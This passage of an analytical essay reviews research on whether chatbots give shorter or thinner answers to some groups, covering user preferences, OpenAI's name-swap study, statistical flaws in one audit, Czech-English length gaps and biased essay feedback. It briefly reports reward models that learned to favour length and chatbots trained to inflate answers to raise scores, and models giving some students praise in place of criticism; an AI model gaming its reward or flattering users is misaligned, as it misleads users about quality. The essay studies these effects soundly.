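Other studies come close without answering the question. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) recorded the age, gender, race and education of 99 readers, but matched the texts for length. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, asked people to find an embassy on a map with the help of either a brief, direct chatbot or a friendly one that added encouragement and local tips. They found no significant evidence that the effect of style differed between women and men. Since the friendly chatbot was both warmer and wordier, this is at best indirect evidence about length. (People who simply read step-by-step directions, with no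 chatbot at all, did best.)

There is better evidence that the length users want depends on the request and the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews research on how people want assistants to communicate, and most of the studies it covers found that the better setting depended on the request, the circumstances or what the user already knew. In one of them, by Yu and colleagues, a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when dining with friends, but not when dining alone. A second experiment found this benefit only when people knew little about their companion.

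In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with three versions of one model. The energetic version averaged 146 words per turn, the neutral one 115 and the methodical one 90. Each of the 26 participants used all three, one for each task, and then rated how much they trusted the assistant and would rely on it.

| Task | Energetic (146 words) | Neutral (115 words) | Methodical (90 words) |
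|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 5.62 | 4.50 | 5.03 |
| Choosing a phone | 4.72 | 5.94 | 4.97 |
| Checking a claim about detox diets | 5.12 | 4.58 | 5.53 |

Participants had no overall favorite among the versions. The versions differed in manner as well as length, and most participants were young men who worked in or studied computing, so the table is a poor guide to what the public wants. But it does show that a single length might serve people badly even within a group of similar users.

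The conversation length that users prefer also seems to depend on what they are asking. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, compared a chatbot that answered at once with one that first asked several questions. For open-ended topics, average satisfaction was 3.64 out of 5 with the immediate answer and 4.33 after seven questions. For simple queries, the extra questions did not improve satisfaction. Several of the 24 participants said their preference depended on the topic, and one said it depended on whether they were in a hurry.

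Personality may matter too, though not always in the expected way. *Why Bother Me Again?* hypothesizes that people who enjoy effortful thinking will prefer detailed replies. A study of music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues, which the same review describes, gives some reason to doubt this. A chart showing why each song was recommended raised the confidence of people who didn't enjoy such thinking and lowered it for those who did.

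There is evidence that readers differ in the answer length they want, and that the same reader wants different lengths at different times. There is almost no evidence that one sex, age group or level of education wants longer answers to the same question than another. Without such evidence, user preferences can justify gaps that arise because groups ask different questions or request different lengths, but not a gap that appears when only a name has changed.

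### Preferences formed by thin service

Even if researchers found that some group prefers short answers, a critic could ask where the preference came from. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one formed by getting used to limited options. Elster contrasts this change, which the fox doesn't notice, with deliberately learning to be content with what one can have.

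Martha Nussbaum gives more serious examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Some women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, had too little food and no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government program told them they were entitled to better. If someone had asked them beforehand, their answers would have made their situation look acceptable.

A much milder version of this could happen with chatbots. People who are used to curt replies from banks and public offices may expect little, ask brief questions and give good ratings to thin answers. A company that trained its model on those ratings would teach it to keep giving these people thin answers.

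Defenders of the preference argument reply that liking short answers isn't in itself a sign of deprivation, since plenty of well-served people like them too. A lawyer who wants one line on a filing deadline, for example, hasn't lowered her expectations. To show that a preference is adaptive, a critic would need evidence that the group's options were limited and that its preferences change when those options improve.

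Researchers could test the second point by giving people fuller answers for a few weeks and then asking again. The closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who showed participants their own 2023 statements about how they wanted AI to behave. Daily chatbot use in the group had since risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old statement still represented their views. This counts against the idea that what people want from chatbots simply follows from exposure to them. But the statements covered much more than length, and the study can't detect habits that people had formed in other services long before.

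The objection is also somewhat disrespectful, because a company that takes men's wishes at face value but treats women's as symptoms is hardly treating women as equals. Nussbaum's own solution avoids most of this problem. She argues that governments should secure a list of basic capabilities for everyone, whatever people say they want, and leave them free to decide whether to use them. Applied to chatbots, this suggests that everyone should get the deadlines, the risks and the route of appeal, while the rest of the answer can be as long or short as the user likes. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original argument, because length would follow preference only once the essential content was included.

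### Choosing a short answer without seeing the long one

Another objection applies even to people with no history of poor service. Danielle may be happy with a 90-word answer because she doesn't know that a 180-word answer would have told her how to appeal. Her satisfaction therefore doesn't show that she would choose the shorter answer over the longer one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in research on people's values. If someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, can choose only between an apple and a banana, the choice won't reveal what they want. The researchers offered 15,000 people in five countries answers written to reflect different values, and the participants' choices varied widely. But when 21 models produced four answers each to the same everyday questions, between 60% and 80% of the sets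 contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none emphasizing economic and physical security. People choosing from such sets can't express a preference for the missing values, just as PRISM's 50-word limit kept people from expressing a preference for longer answers.

One might reply that we often rely on others to decide what to leave out. A patient can accept her doctor's short explanation without hearing every rare side effect, as long as she would still have been content with it had she known what the long one contained. On this view, Daniel has lost nothing if the missing 90 words were background he would have skipped. If they explained how to appeal, however, Danielle's contentment with the short answer counts for little.

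A chatbot can make this kind of informed choice easier by ending a short answer with a line of about fifteen words on what it left out, such as an offer to explain what to do if the company refuses a refund. But in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of people asking an AI about their health, participants didn't always notice the AI's questions. Users may miss an offer at the end of an answer just as easily, so a chatbot shouldn't rely on one for anything they can't safely do without.

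### Asking users and guessing for them

The simplest way to find out how much people want to read is to ask them. When OpenAI introduced custom instructions in ChatGPT in July 2023, the form included a prompt about how long or short responses should generally be. In November 2024, Anthropic let Claude users choose from preset styles, including concise and explanatory ones. OpenAI added a setting for low, medium or high verbosity to its developer interface with GPT-5 in August 2025. The developer controls that setting, so a phone company could choose short answers for all its customers without asking them.

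Chatbots can also infer preferences from past conversations or from what they know about the user, but people like this less than having the chatbot use preferences they have stated. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how useful and comfortable various methods would be and how much control they would keep. Using preferences that people had written down scored about 76 out of 100, while using details such as age, gender and education scored about 61.

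Inferring what users want also seems to work less well. The participants' behavior, such as which model they wrote to first, matched the favorite in their explicit judgments only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance among four models. One of the four models each participant tried had received their demographic details or a fuller profile. Its opening answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the same kind of model without that information, and people chose them less often. Most of the difference in how often people chose them disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length.

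This doesn't show that the personal details caused the shorter answers. The instructions that contained them may have done so, and some participants got a larger model in this condition than in the others. These were also fairly small open models, and leading chatbots may use such information better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a personalized length is the length a person wants, since a model can easily pick up a stereotype instead. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), the preferences that a model invented for a fictional AI professor leaned towards long answers, perhaps because the model assumed that professors like detail.

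Stated preferences also have weaknesses. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, people said they valued long, comprehensive answers but reported scanning them for the relevant parts. A single length setting is also a poor fit, given the evidence that the length people want changes from one request to the next. Someone who chooses concise answers while cooking may forget to change the setting before asking about a tax penalty. If younger users are more likely to discover the setting, older users will more often be left with the company's default.

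A company can explain a gap in answer length much better if users chose the length in a setting than if the chatbot guessed what they wanted. If more men than women choose concise answers, men's answers will be shorter on average because they asked for that, and a woman who makes the same choice will get the same result. A user who asks for shorter answers presumably still wants to know every deadline and step, so a chatbot should cut apologies and repetition first.

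## Whether chatbots give some groups shorter answers

Both arguments depend on chatbots giving some groups shorter answers than others, but few researchers have measured whether they do. The gaps they report between women and men, and between ethnic or religious groups, are very small or too uncertain to rely on. Answers in English and Czech differ much more clearly in length, though part of that gap comes from the languages themselves.

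### Women's and men's names in ChatGPT

OpenAI ran the largest test, in which Eloundou and colleagues re-sent the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, changing only the first name stored for the user. They used common women's names, such as Ashley, and men's names, such as Anthony. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI used widely at the time, wrote the answers. The researchers released their results in October 2024 and published them at a conference in 2025.

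To limit how many private chats people had to read, the researchers had a larger model, GPT-4o, compare the answers in four steps:

1. GPT-4o read seven pairs of answers at a time and suggested differences between them in a few words, such as "uses simpler language". The researchers didn't tell it which answers had gone to women.
2. It merged similar suggestions and turned each into a question, such as which response uses simpler language.
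3. It answered every question for every pair twice, with the two answers in reverse order the second time, because models often favor one position regardless of content.
4. The researchers kept only the differences that passed a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard of significance the more questions one asks.

Each difference then got a score, which is the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the female name showed more of the feature. Ties counted as half, so 50% means no difference. These were the most significant differences across 100,000 messages:

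| Feature | Score for female names |
|---|---|
| Uses general, layman-friendly language | 53% |
| Gives simpler explanations | 53% |
| Gives concise, straightforward answers | 52% |
| Elaborates more on each point in a list | 47% |
| Uses more specific and technical terms | 47% |
| Has a slightly more professional tone | 46% |

A score of 52% means that women got the more concise answer four percentage points more often than men did, however many pairs tied. If GPT-4o had judged 60% of the pairs equally concise, for example, the woman's answer would have been more concise in 22% of pairs and the man's in 18%, so the score is not the share of women who got a more concise answer.

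That lead is almost certainly not due to chance. With 100,000 messages, random variation would rarely move the score by more than about 0.3 points. But a study this large can detect differences that no user would notice. Suppose that GPT-4o simply picked the shorter answer as the more concise one, and that answers to the same message typically vary by about 20 words either side of their average. A score of 52% would then correspond to an average gap of about 1.4 words. If answers varied by 50 words, the gap would be about 3.5 words. (In general, it is about 0.07 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.)

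In a fuller version of the paper, from March 2025, Eloundou and colleagues report even smaller differences. Answers to female names scored 51.3% for concision, 48.6% for including additional aspects or context, and 48.7% for including more specific examples. The last two scores matter more to the argument about worse service than concision does, because they concern what the answers contain.

GPT-4o's judgments may also differ from those of human readers. The researchers asked crowd workers to compare about 50 pairs of answers for each of two features, simpler language and technical terms. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating was 0.48 for simpler language and 0.67 for technical terms, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o and the workers agreed on which answer used simpler language only 58% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o rated one of two grammar corrections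 as certainly simpler, while the workers rated the other as slightly simpler.

Eloundou and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a proof of concept and expect human ratings to be even closer to 50%. They never checked the concision ratings against human judgment. Word counts would have been a more reliable measure of length, since they don't depend on judgment, but they reported only ratings.

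In a separate test, GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and conciseness. The average grades for female and male names differed by less than 0.1%, and none of the differences was significant. This is some evidence that women's answers weren't missing much, though a five-point grade is too coarse to reflect the loss of one example or a few words.

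The direction was fairly consistent across the kinds of task for which Eloundou and colleagues list a difference in length:

| Task | Feature | Score for female names |
|---|---|---|
| Providing company information | Longer | 48.1% |
| Writing a performance review | Longer | 48.4% |
| Generating creative prompts | Shorter | 51.6% |
| Giving career advice | More concise | 51.6% |
| Debugging code | Shorter | 50.8% |

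The method found no significant difference between groups in the length of restaurant recommendations or letters of recommendation. The lengths may still have differed, because GPT-4o tested only the differences it had suggested in the first step.

The results for race don't show minorities consistently getting shorter answers. In the fuller version, Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4o rated answers to Asian names as longer than answers to white names, with a score of 50.7%. The score for Hispanic names was 50.6%. The ratings showed no significant differences of any kind between Black and white names.

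At the time, ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats, so a stored name could not have affected answers in the rest. A name inside the request may not affect length either. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) found no significant effect on word count when they changed only the name that a model had to put at the end of an email or letter. The OpenAI figures describe a small model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

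### When the prompt sets the length

The career-advice experiment by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues looks at first like good evidence that models write equally long answers for everyone. Between December 20, 2025 and January 5, 2026, they put 30 questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, each with eight different descriptions of the user. Each model gave one answer to every combination, or 240 answers in all. Averaging their published word counts by sex, age and origin gives these figures:

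| Group | GPT-4 (words) | Llama 3.1 (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 152.6 | 149.9 |
| Men | 152.6 | 147.8 |
| Older | 153.0 | 147.6 |
| Younger | 152.2 | 150.1 |
| Immigrant | 153.3 | 148.3 |
| US-born | 151.9 | 149.4 |

No gap is larger than 2.5 words, but the prompt had asked for about 120 to 150 words in a fixed format. The researchers did this so that differences in length wouldn't distort their comparison of tone. We therefore can't tell from this result how long the answers would have been without those instructions.

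It suggests that a company could keep average answer lengths nearly equal by setting a target, even when users state their age, sex and origin. The tone may still vary, as GPT-4's hedging did.

### Explanations of decisions about people

Veldanda's May 2026 study let answer length vary up to a limit of 512 tokens, very roughly 380 words. It used 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario stated a decision, and the model had to explain it for two people who differed only in a sign of group membership. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B each did this for all 80 scenarios, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

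Pairs differed by 29.9 words on average. Veldanda reports that this difference and seven others, in features such as sentiment and reading level, are highly significant, and concludes that the disparities between groups are systematic.

The statistics don't support that conclusion, because the main test uses the absolute difference, which is the size of the gap within a pair regardless of direction. The absolute difference is 30 whether a woman's explanation is 30 words longer than a man's or 30 words shorter. The test then checks whether absolute differences are typically greater than zero.

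The absolute difference in word count between two explanations is nearly always above zero, because it can't be negative and two explanations rarely have exactly the same number of words. If none of 400 pairs match exactly, the standard version of Veldanda's test gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷ or less, however small the gaps are and whichever group they favor. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Veldanda's smallest p-values are about this size. They can't show that one group got longer explanations than the other, only that the explanations within a pair differed in length.

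### Differences that chance alone produces

We can work out how large the absolute difference would be if a model treated two groups in exactly the same way. Suppose that explanations for both groups average 150 words, with a standard deviation of 20 words, and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If we pick one explanation from each group at random, the difference between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or 28.3 words. The average absolute difference is then:

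28.3 × √(2/π) ≈ 22.6 words

So two groups that the model treats identically would still appear to differ by 22.6 words per pair.

The effect size has the same problem. Veldanda divides the average absolute difference by its standard deviation and calls a result of 0.8 or more large. In this example, the standard deviation of the absolute difference is 28.3 × √(1 − 2/π), or about 17.1 words, so the effect size is 22.6 / 17.1, or 1.32. The original 20 words cancel out, so normally distributed noise of any size gives 1.32, which counts as a large effect. All the effect sizes in the paper are lower, ranging from 0.457 for overall word count to 1.186 for the reading level of explanations about Muslims and Christians.

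A few extreme pairs reduce these effect sizes by increasing the standard deviation more than the average, so the low values don't mean that the models varied less than chance would predict. Qwen3 produced many of the extreme pairs, sometimes writing fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Its average gap was 74.0 words, compared with about 19 for the other four models together.

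One possible cause of Qwen3's extremes, unrelated to groups, is the 512-token limit. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Veldanda removed this reasoning before counting words. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, long reasoning would have left little room for the explanation.

Veldanda set the models' temperature to zero. At that setting, a model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should give nearly the same answer every time. The change of name must therefore have caused most of the difference within a pair. But changing James to Robert might have had as large an effect as changing James to Mary, because one different word early in an answer can change everything that follows. To show that the group matters, a researcher needs to measure how much answers change when the name changes but the group stays the same.

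### How to test for a gap between groups

Researchers can distinguish group differences from random variation by adding a signed difference and a control pair. The signed difference is group B's average answer length minus group A's. It is close to zero when a model treats both groups alike, because random gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A control pair is two names from the same group. If researchers send the same request under the names Daniel, David and Danielle, the gap between Daniel's and David's answers shows how much the length changes for reasons other than sex.

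The two additions detect different things. Suppose again that answers have a standard deviation of 20 words:

| What the model does | Average signed difference | Average absolute difference, Daniel and Danielle | Average absolute difference, Daniel and David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both sexes alike | 0 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Gives women 20 extra words | +20 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| Gives women 20 extra words on half of topics and 20 fewer on the rest | 0 | 28.0 | 22.6 |

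The signed difference reveals the second case but not the third, where the gaps cancel out. The control pair does reveal the third, because Daniel's answers differ more from Danielle's than from David's. Veldanda's effect size would hardly help with either, since it would rise only from 1.32 to 1.37. A real test would also use many names for each sex, in case one name has an unusual effect.

Eloundou and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they counted harmful stereotypes. In their example, a user asks for simple "ece" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs of responses will give the woman childcare projects and the man engineering projects. Each of those pairs looks sexist on its own, but another quarter will show the reverse. The researchers therefore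 subtracted the reverse cases from the stereotyped ones, which gives zero in this example.

Detecting a small difference in average length between groups takes a large sample. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 words, a study needs about 250 independent pairs of answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-word gap, and more than 6,000 to detect a one-word gap. A study of a few hundred pairs that finds no difference therefore does not rule out a gap as small as the one OpenAI's ratings suggest.

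### Who got the longer explanations

Veldanda also reports signed differences, which are much more informative than the headline results. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences, but we can estimate the margins from the overall spread of the gaps. The estimates below assume that the spread is the same for every comparison and that all pairs are independent.

| Comparison | Pairs | Signed difference (words) | Approximate margin of error | Signed difference (distinct reasons) |
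|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3 | ±14 | +1.25 |
| Racial minorities minus white people | 145 | −2.2 | ±12 | +0.44 |
| Older minus younger people | 75 | −2.6 | ±16 | −0.31 |
| Muslims minus Christians | 40 | −14.2 | ±22 | −1.55 |
| People in two minority groups minus others | 35 | +3.5 | ±24 | +0.23 |

Only the difference between women and men is larger than its margin of error, and it favors women. With five comparisons, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 7% of the time. The explanations for racial minorities were slightly shorter but contained slightly more reasons, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

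The result for Muslims would be more worrying if it held up. Explanations for Muslims were shorter than those for Christians in 65% of pairs and gave fewer reasons in 62%. But all 40 pairs come from eight scenarios, each used with five models. If the models tend to respond similarly to a scenario, the pairs aren't independent and the true margin of error is wider. The sample is also so small that two pairs in which the Muslim's explanation was 300 words shorter would be enough to produce the whole 14-word difference.

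It is also unclear whether Veldanda corrected these results for multiple comparisons. The paper says that all multiple comparisons use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the share of false positives among significant results. However, it marks the signed differences as significant whenever p is below 0.05. There are 25 of these differences (five comparisons on five measures), so we would expect one or two to pass that threshold by chance. Four did: length and number of reasons for women, and reading level and number of reasons for Muslims.

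The paper gives a p-value of 0.032 for the number of reasons in explanations about Muslims. If this is uncorrected, the result is not significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which would require at least 16 of the 25 results to be about that strong. Only four had p-values below 0.05. The finding about the length of women's explanations is also borderline. Women got the longer explanation in 60% of 105 pairs, or about 63, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.05 if few pairs tied.

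Noise could also explain why instructions did little to reduce the gaps in Veldanda's study. Telling Qwen3 and GPT-OSS to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the absolute difference in length. When Qwen3 was told to ignore personal characteristics, its average gap rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words, though this increase wasn't significant either. Veldanda suggests that the models learned these inequalities in training. But if the gaps were mostly noise, we wouldn't expect an instruction to treat people equally to remove them. The instructions did have a small effect on GPT-OSS, reducing the average gap in the number of distinct reasons from 4.2 to about 3.2.

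The study therefore gives weak evidence that models write longer explanations of decisions about women, and weaker evidence that they write less about Muslims. The result for women doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that answers to women are slightly more concise, because the study concerns texts about people, not answers to users.

### Answers in Czech and English

The clearest gap in length is between languages. Tichá, Přibyl and Krátká, in *English-Czech Output Bias in LLMs*, put 48 school geometry questions to six chatbots in both languages on June 12, 2025. They started a new chat for each question and collected 576 answers. Every chatbot wrote more in English:

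| Chatbot | Extra words in English | Extra characters in English |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54 | 212 |
| Claude | 57 | 262 |
| Gemini | 75 | 219 |
| Mistral Large | 74 | 335 |
| Copilot, quick mode | 60 | 174 |
| Copilot, deep-thinking mode | 167 | 875 |

These are signed differences, so random variation in both directions would have cancelled out. All twelve are significant at the 5% level. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but most of the p-values are so small that a correction would make no difference. The largest is 0.03, for Gemini's difference in characters.

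Word counts exaggerate the gap, however, because English needs more words than Czech to give the same information. One of the questions, "What are the properties of a rhombus?", has seven words in English, while the Czech version, "Jaké vlastnosti má kosočtverec?", has four. Czech has no articles, and it often uses word endings where English uses separate words.

For this reason, Tichá and colleagues also counted characters. They thought English answers might have more words but fewer characters than Czech ones, but the English answers had more of both. Character counts are fairer but still imperfect. The rhombus question has 37 characters in English and 31 in Czech, while a question about why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has 65 in English and 70 in Czech.

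Comparing word and character counts gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from grammar. A typical English word takes up five or six characters, including the space after it. In quick mode, Copilot's English answers had 60 more words but only 174 more characters, enough for about 30 typical words. Perhaps half of the gap in words therefore reflects the way English is written. In deep-thinking mode, the English answers had about five extra characters for each extra word, so they probably did contain a good deal more text.

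Language may not be the only cause. The researchers sent the Czech questions from the Czech Republic but routed the English ones so that they appeared to come from Florida, and some chatbots may also adjust their answers to the user's location. Sending English questions from the Czech Republic and Czech questions from Florida would have separated the two effects.

We also don't know whether Czech users got less geometry, because Tichá and colleagues didn't count the definitions, properties or steps of reasoning in the answers. They began the study because their earlier work on geometry questions had found, contrary to their expectations, that most models gave more detailed answers in Czech than in English. That earlier study looked at geometric features, not length, so the Czech answers may be shorter and still contain as much mathematics, or more.

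## Whether longer answers help people more

A Czech student who gets a shorter geometry answer than an English-speaking student is worse off only if the missing text would have helped. Longer answers usually contain more information, but the information grows more slowly than the word count. Studies of essay feedback and financial advice show that two answers of the same length can also differ in their most useful parts.

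### Eighteen thousand conversations about cooking

The most detailed evidence on length and information comes from *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026). The researchers began with 30 conversations in which people followed recipes with help from a chat assistant that a human secretly operated. They sorted these people into four writing styles. Sixteen were terse, typing things like "next" and asking few questions. Six were engaged and asked many questions. Seven regularly thanked the assistant and softened their requests, and one was extremely polite. The researchers added a fifth, rude style, although nobody in the sample had been rude.

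They then had one language model play the user and another play the assistant. They ran 200 conversations for each combination of five styles, six recipes and three assistants, for a total of 18,000. The assistants were small open models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, much weaker than leading chatbots. At each step of a recipe, the simulated user could ask up to two questions about the task, the science behind it or the history of the dish.

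A model also counted the information nuggets in everything the assistant wrote at each step. On 158 steps that people also counted, its counts correlated with theirs at 0.70, close to the 0.73 between two human counters. It was off by 0.8 nuggets on average, a large error when a typical step contains about two. Averages over thousands of steps are more reliable if the errors don't favor one style.

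All three assistants gave engaged users more words and more information per step than terse ones:

| Assistant | Terse users | Engaged users | Extra words | Extra nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30.3 words, 1.46 nuggets | 57.5 words, 2.02 nuggets | 89% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 42.6 words, 1.59 nuggets | 76.9 words, 2.16 nuggets | 81% | 36% |
| Llama | 42.8 words, 1.87 nuggets | 69.8 words, 2.26 nuggets | 63% | 21% |

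Qwen wrote 27 more words per step for engaged users than for terse ones, and those words added a little over half a nugget. The extra text therefore contained much less information per word than the rest, but over a ten-step recipe it would still give an engaged user five or six more nuggets than a terse one.

Some of those things were answers to questions that terse users never asked, so the study doesn't show how much a person gains from getting a longer answer to the same question. Terse users may also have wanted short answers.

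Elsweiler and colleagues also report nuggets per 100 words, but these figures don't match the nugget and word counts in the table. For Qwen, they give 2.45 for terse users and 2.03 for engaged ones, whereas dividing the table's nuggets by its words gives 4.8 and 3.5. The researchers estimated each measure with a separate statistical model, and they converted the word figures back from logarithms, which gives a lower number than an ordinary average when a few answers are very long. Both calculations show that terse users got denser answers, but by 21% in one and 37% in the other, so it's safer not to mix them.

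### Where extra words stop adding much

In the cooking conversations, the number of nuggets of information rose steeply over the first few dozen words and then flattened. Beyond about 50 to 100 words per step, more text often added less than half a nugget. Elsweiler and colleagues suggest that once an assistant has answered the question, any further text tends to be wordiness, formatting or hedging.

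This doesn't make 100 words a sensible limit for every answer. A question about how deep to score duck skin has a short answer, but advice on appealing a tax penalty might stay informative for several hundred words. The early rise may also look steeper than it should, because in about 15% of cases the researchers told the assistants to apologize for not having an answer. Those replies would tend to be short and contain no nuggets.

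Sometimes the longer answer contained less. DeepSeek gave rude users 66 words and 1.73 nuggets per step, but gave the polite and engaged group 50 words and 1.87 nuggets. Anyone comparing word counts would conclude that the rude users got better service. (The pattern wasn't general, since Llama gave rude users slightly more of both.)

A nugget count also gives every fact equal value. The safe temperature for fried chicken and the century in which cooks first made béchamel each count as one nugget. Elsweiler and colleagues acknowledge that nuggets aren't the same as usefulness. The study shows that longer answers tend to contain more information, with diminishing returns, but it can't show how much they helped users, because nobody cooked anything from these conversations.

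### How length came to look like quality

One could try to find out whether longer answers help people more by asking them which answers they prefer. For years, developers have asked people to choose between pairs of answers and used those choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed how this process can turn a slight preference for length into a strong one. In one set of human judgments, people preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, not much more than chance. But the scores from a reward model trained on those judgments had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When a chatbot was trained to raise those scores, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in score remained.

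The researchers also tried rewarding the chatbot only for approaching a longer target length. Simulated raters preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after normal training. People may have had good reason to prefer longer answers, since these often contain more information, but the reward model seems to have learned mostly that longer was better.

Models that judge other models also had a bias toward longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a popular test in which GPT-4 Turbo compared a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with a standard set. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the standard answers, so its win rate against itself was 50% by definition. That rate fell to 22.9% when the researchers told it to answer concisely but keep all the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they told it to give as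 much detail as possible.

To correct for this, they modeled the judge's choices with three terms:

P(judge prefers the answer) = logistic(model + length difference + request)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term represents how good the chatbot is, the second how much longer its answer is than the standard one, and the third how hard the request is. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. With this adjustment, the concise version's win rate rose to 41.9% and the detailed version's fell to 51.6%.

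The correction also raised the rankings' correlation with real users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 chatbots in the comparison, this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The concise version still lost more often than it won. It may have left out something valuable, or the correction may not have removed all the bias.

### What has changed since then

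Preferences for length now vary from one judge to another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs in which the longer answer contained only extra filler. Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash still leaned towards it, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer. (GPT-4o was also the grader that found no quality gap in OpenAI's study of names, so padding probably didn't hide one.)

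In other pairs, the researchers had cut one answer short, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This proves little about the two Gemini models and Llama, which might have chosen it for its length alone, but it is better evidence that GPT-4o and Claude can tell a complete answer from a padded one.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models penalize wordiness, after developers chose training data to remove a preference for long answers. These models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a correct one.

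*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* compared 57 models by release date and found no consistent trend in answer length. Many models added background, qualifications or restatements when answering factual questions that needed only a few words. They also tended to write at length when a message was too vague to answer, although a short clarifying question would be more useful.

An auditor who uses a model to grade two groups' answers first needs to test whether length alone affects the scores. If the model gives padded answers higher scores, the audit could find worse service for the group with shorter answers even if both groups got the same advice. If the model penalizes wordiness, the audit could miss cases where shorter answers left out useful advice.

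### Confidence without accuracy

Human readers can also mistake length for quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to factual questions and its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

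The group with longer answers could be the one at a disadvantage. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time for everyone, but its longer explanations lead men to believe it is right 90% of the time, while women believe it is right 75% of the time. Men would then be more likely to act on its mistakes. They would probably also rate the service more highly, so anyone relying on a satisfaction survey would wrongly conclude that women were worse off.

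The finding by Steyvers and colleagues applies best to questions with one correct answer, which is complete without an explanation. If someone asks how to dispute a phone bill, the steps are the answer, and leaving one out makes it less useful whether or not the user's confidence changes. The study measured what people believed about the answers, not how well they could act on them.

They also found that people were better at judging the model's accuracy when the wording of an explanation reflected how confident the model was. A short phrase such as "I'm not sure" can therefore help a reader more than another paragraph of explanation.

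### Praise in place of criticism

Chatbot feedback on schoolwork can lose substance without necessarily getting shorter. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama) 600 essays by middle school students and asked for comments to help the writers revise. Half the essays were about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers sent each essay repeatedly, adding a different sentence about the student each time, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is female".

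They then looked for words that were significantly more common under one label than under another:

| Label | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, appreciate | specific, explain, data |
| English language learner | No label | spelling, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
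| Low achiever | High achiever | error, unclear, vague | great, nuanced, exploring |

Tan and colleagues conclude that students labeled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. Earlier research found that some human teachers also went easy on minority students for fear of seeming racist. Calling a student's story powerful can take as many words as asking for evidence from the article, but the student learns what to fix only from the request for evidence.

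Students labeled as low achievers received brief comments, mostly about errors, while those labeled as high achievers received fuller comments that suggested ways to develop their arguments. A word count might have shown this difference, but the researchers didn't report the length of the comments.

To measure the size of these shifts, the researchers calculated what share of the feedback consisted of the 20 words most typical of each label. For the "Black" label, the share rose from about 1.0% with no label to 2.9%. Some increase was guaranteed because they had picked those words for being more common in the same feedback. Word frequencies also don't measure how many criticisms each student received, and no students revised their essays using the comments.

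When the prompt gave a name such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily instead of a label, some of the same words became more common, but the effects were smaller and less consistent. This matters for ordinary chats, where a model is more likely to have a user's name than a statement of their race. School software, however, may be connected to records of a student's background, grades and disabilities.

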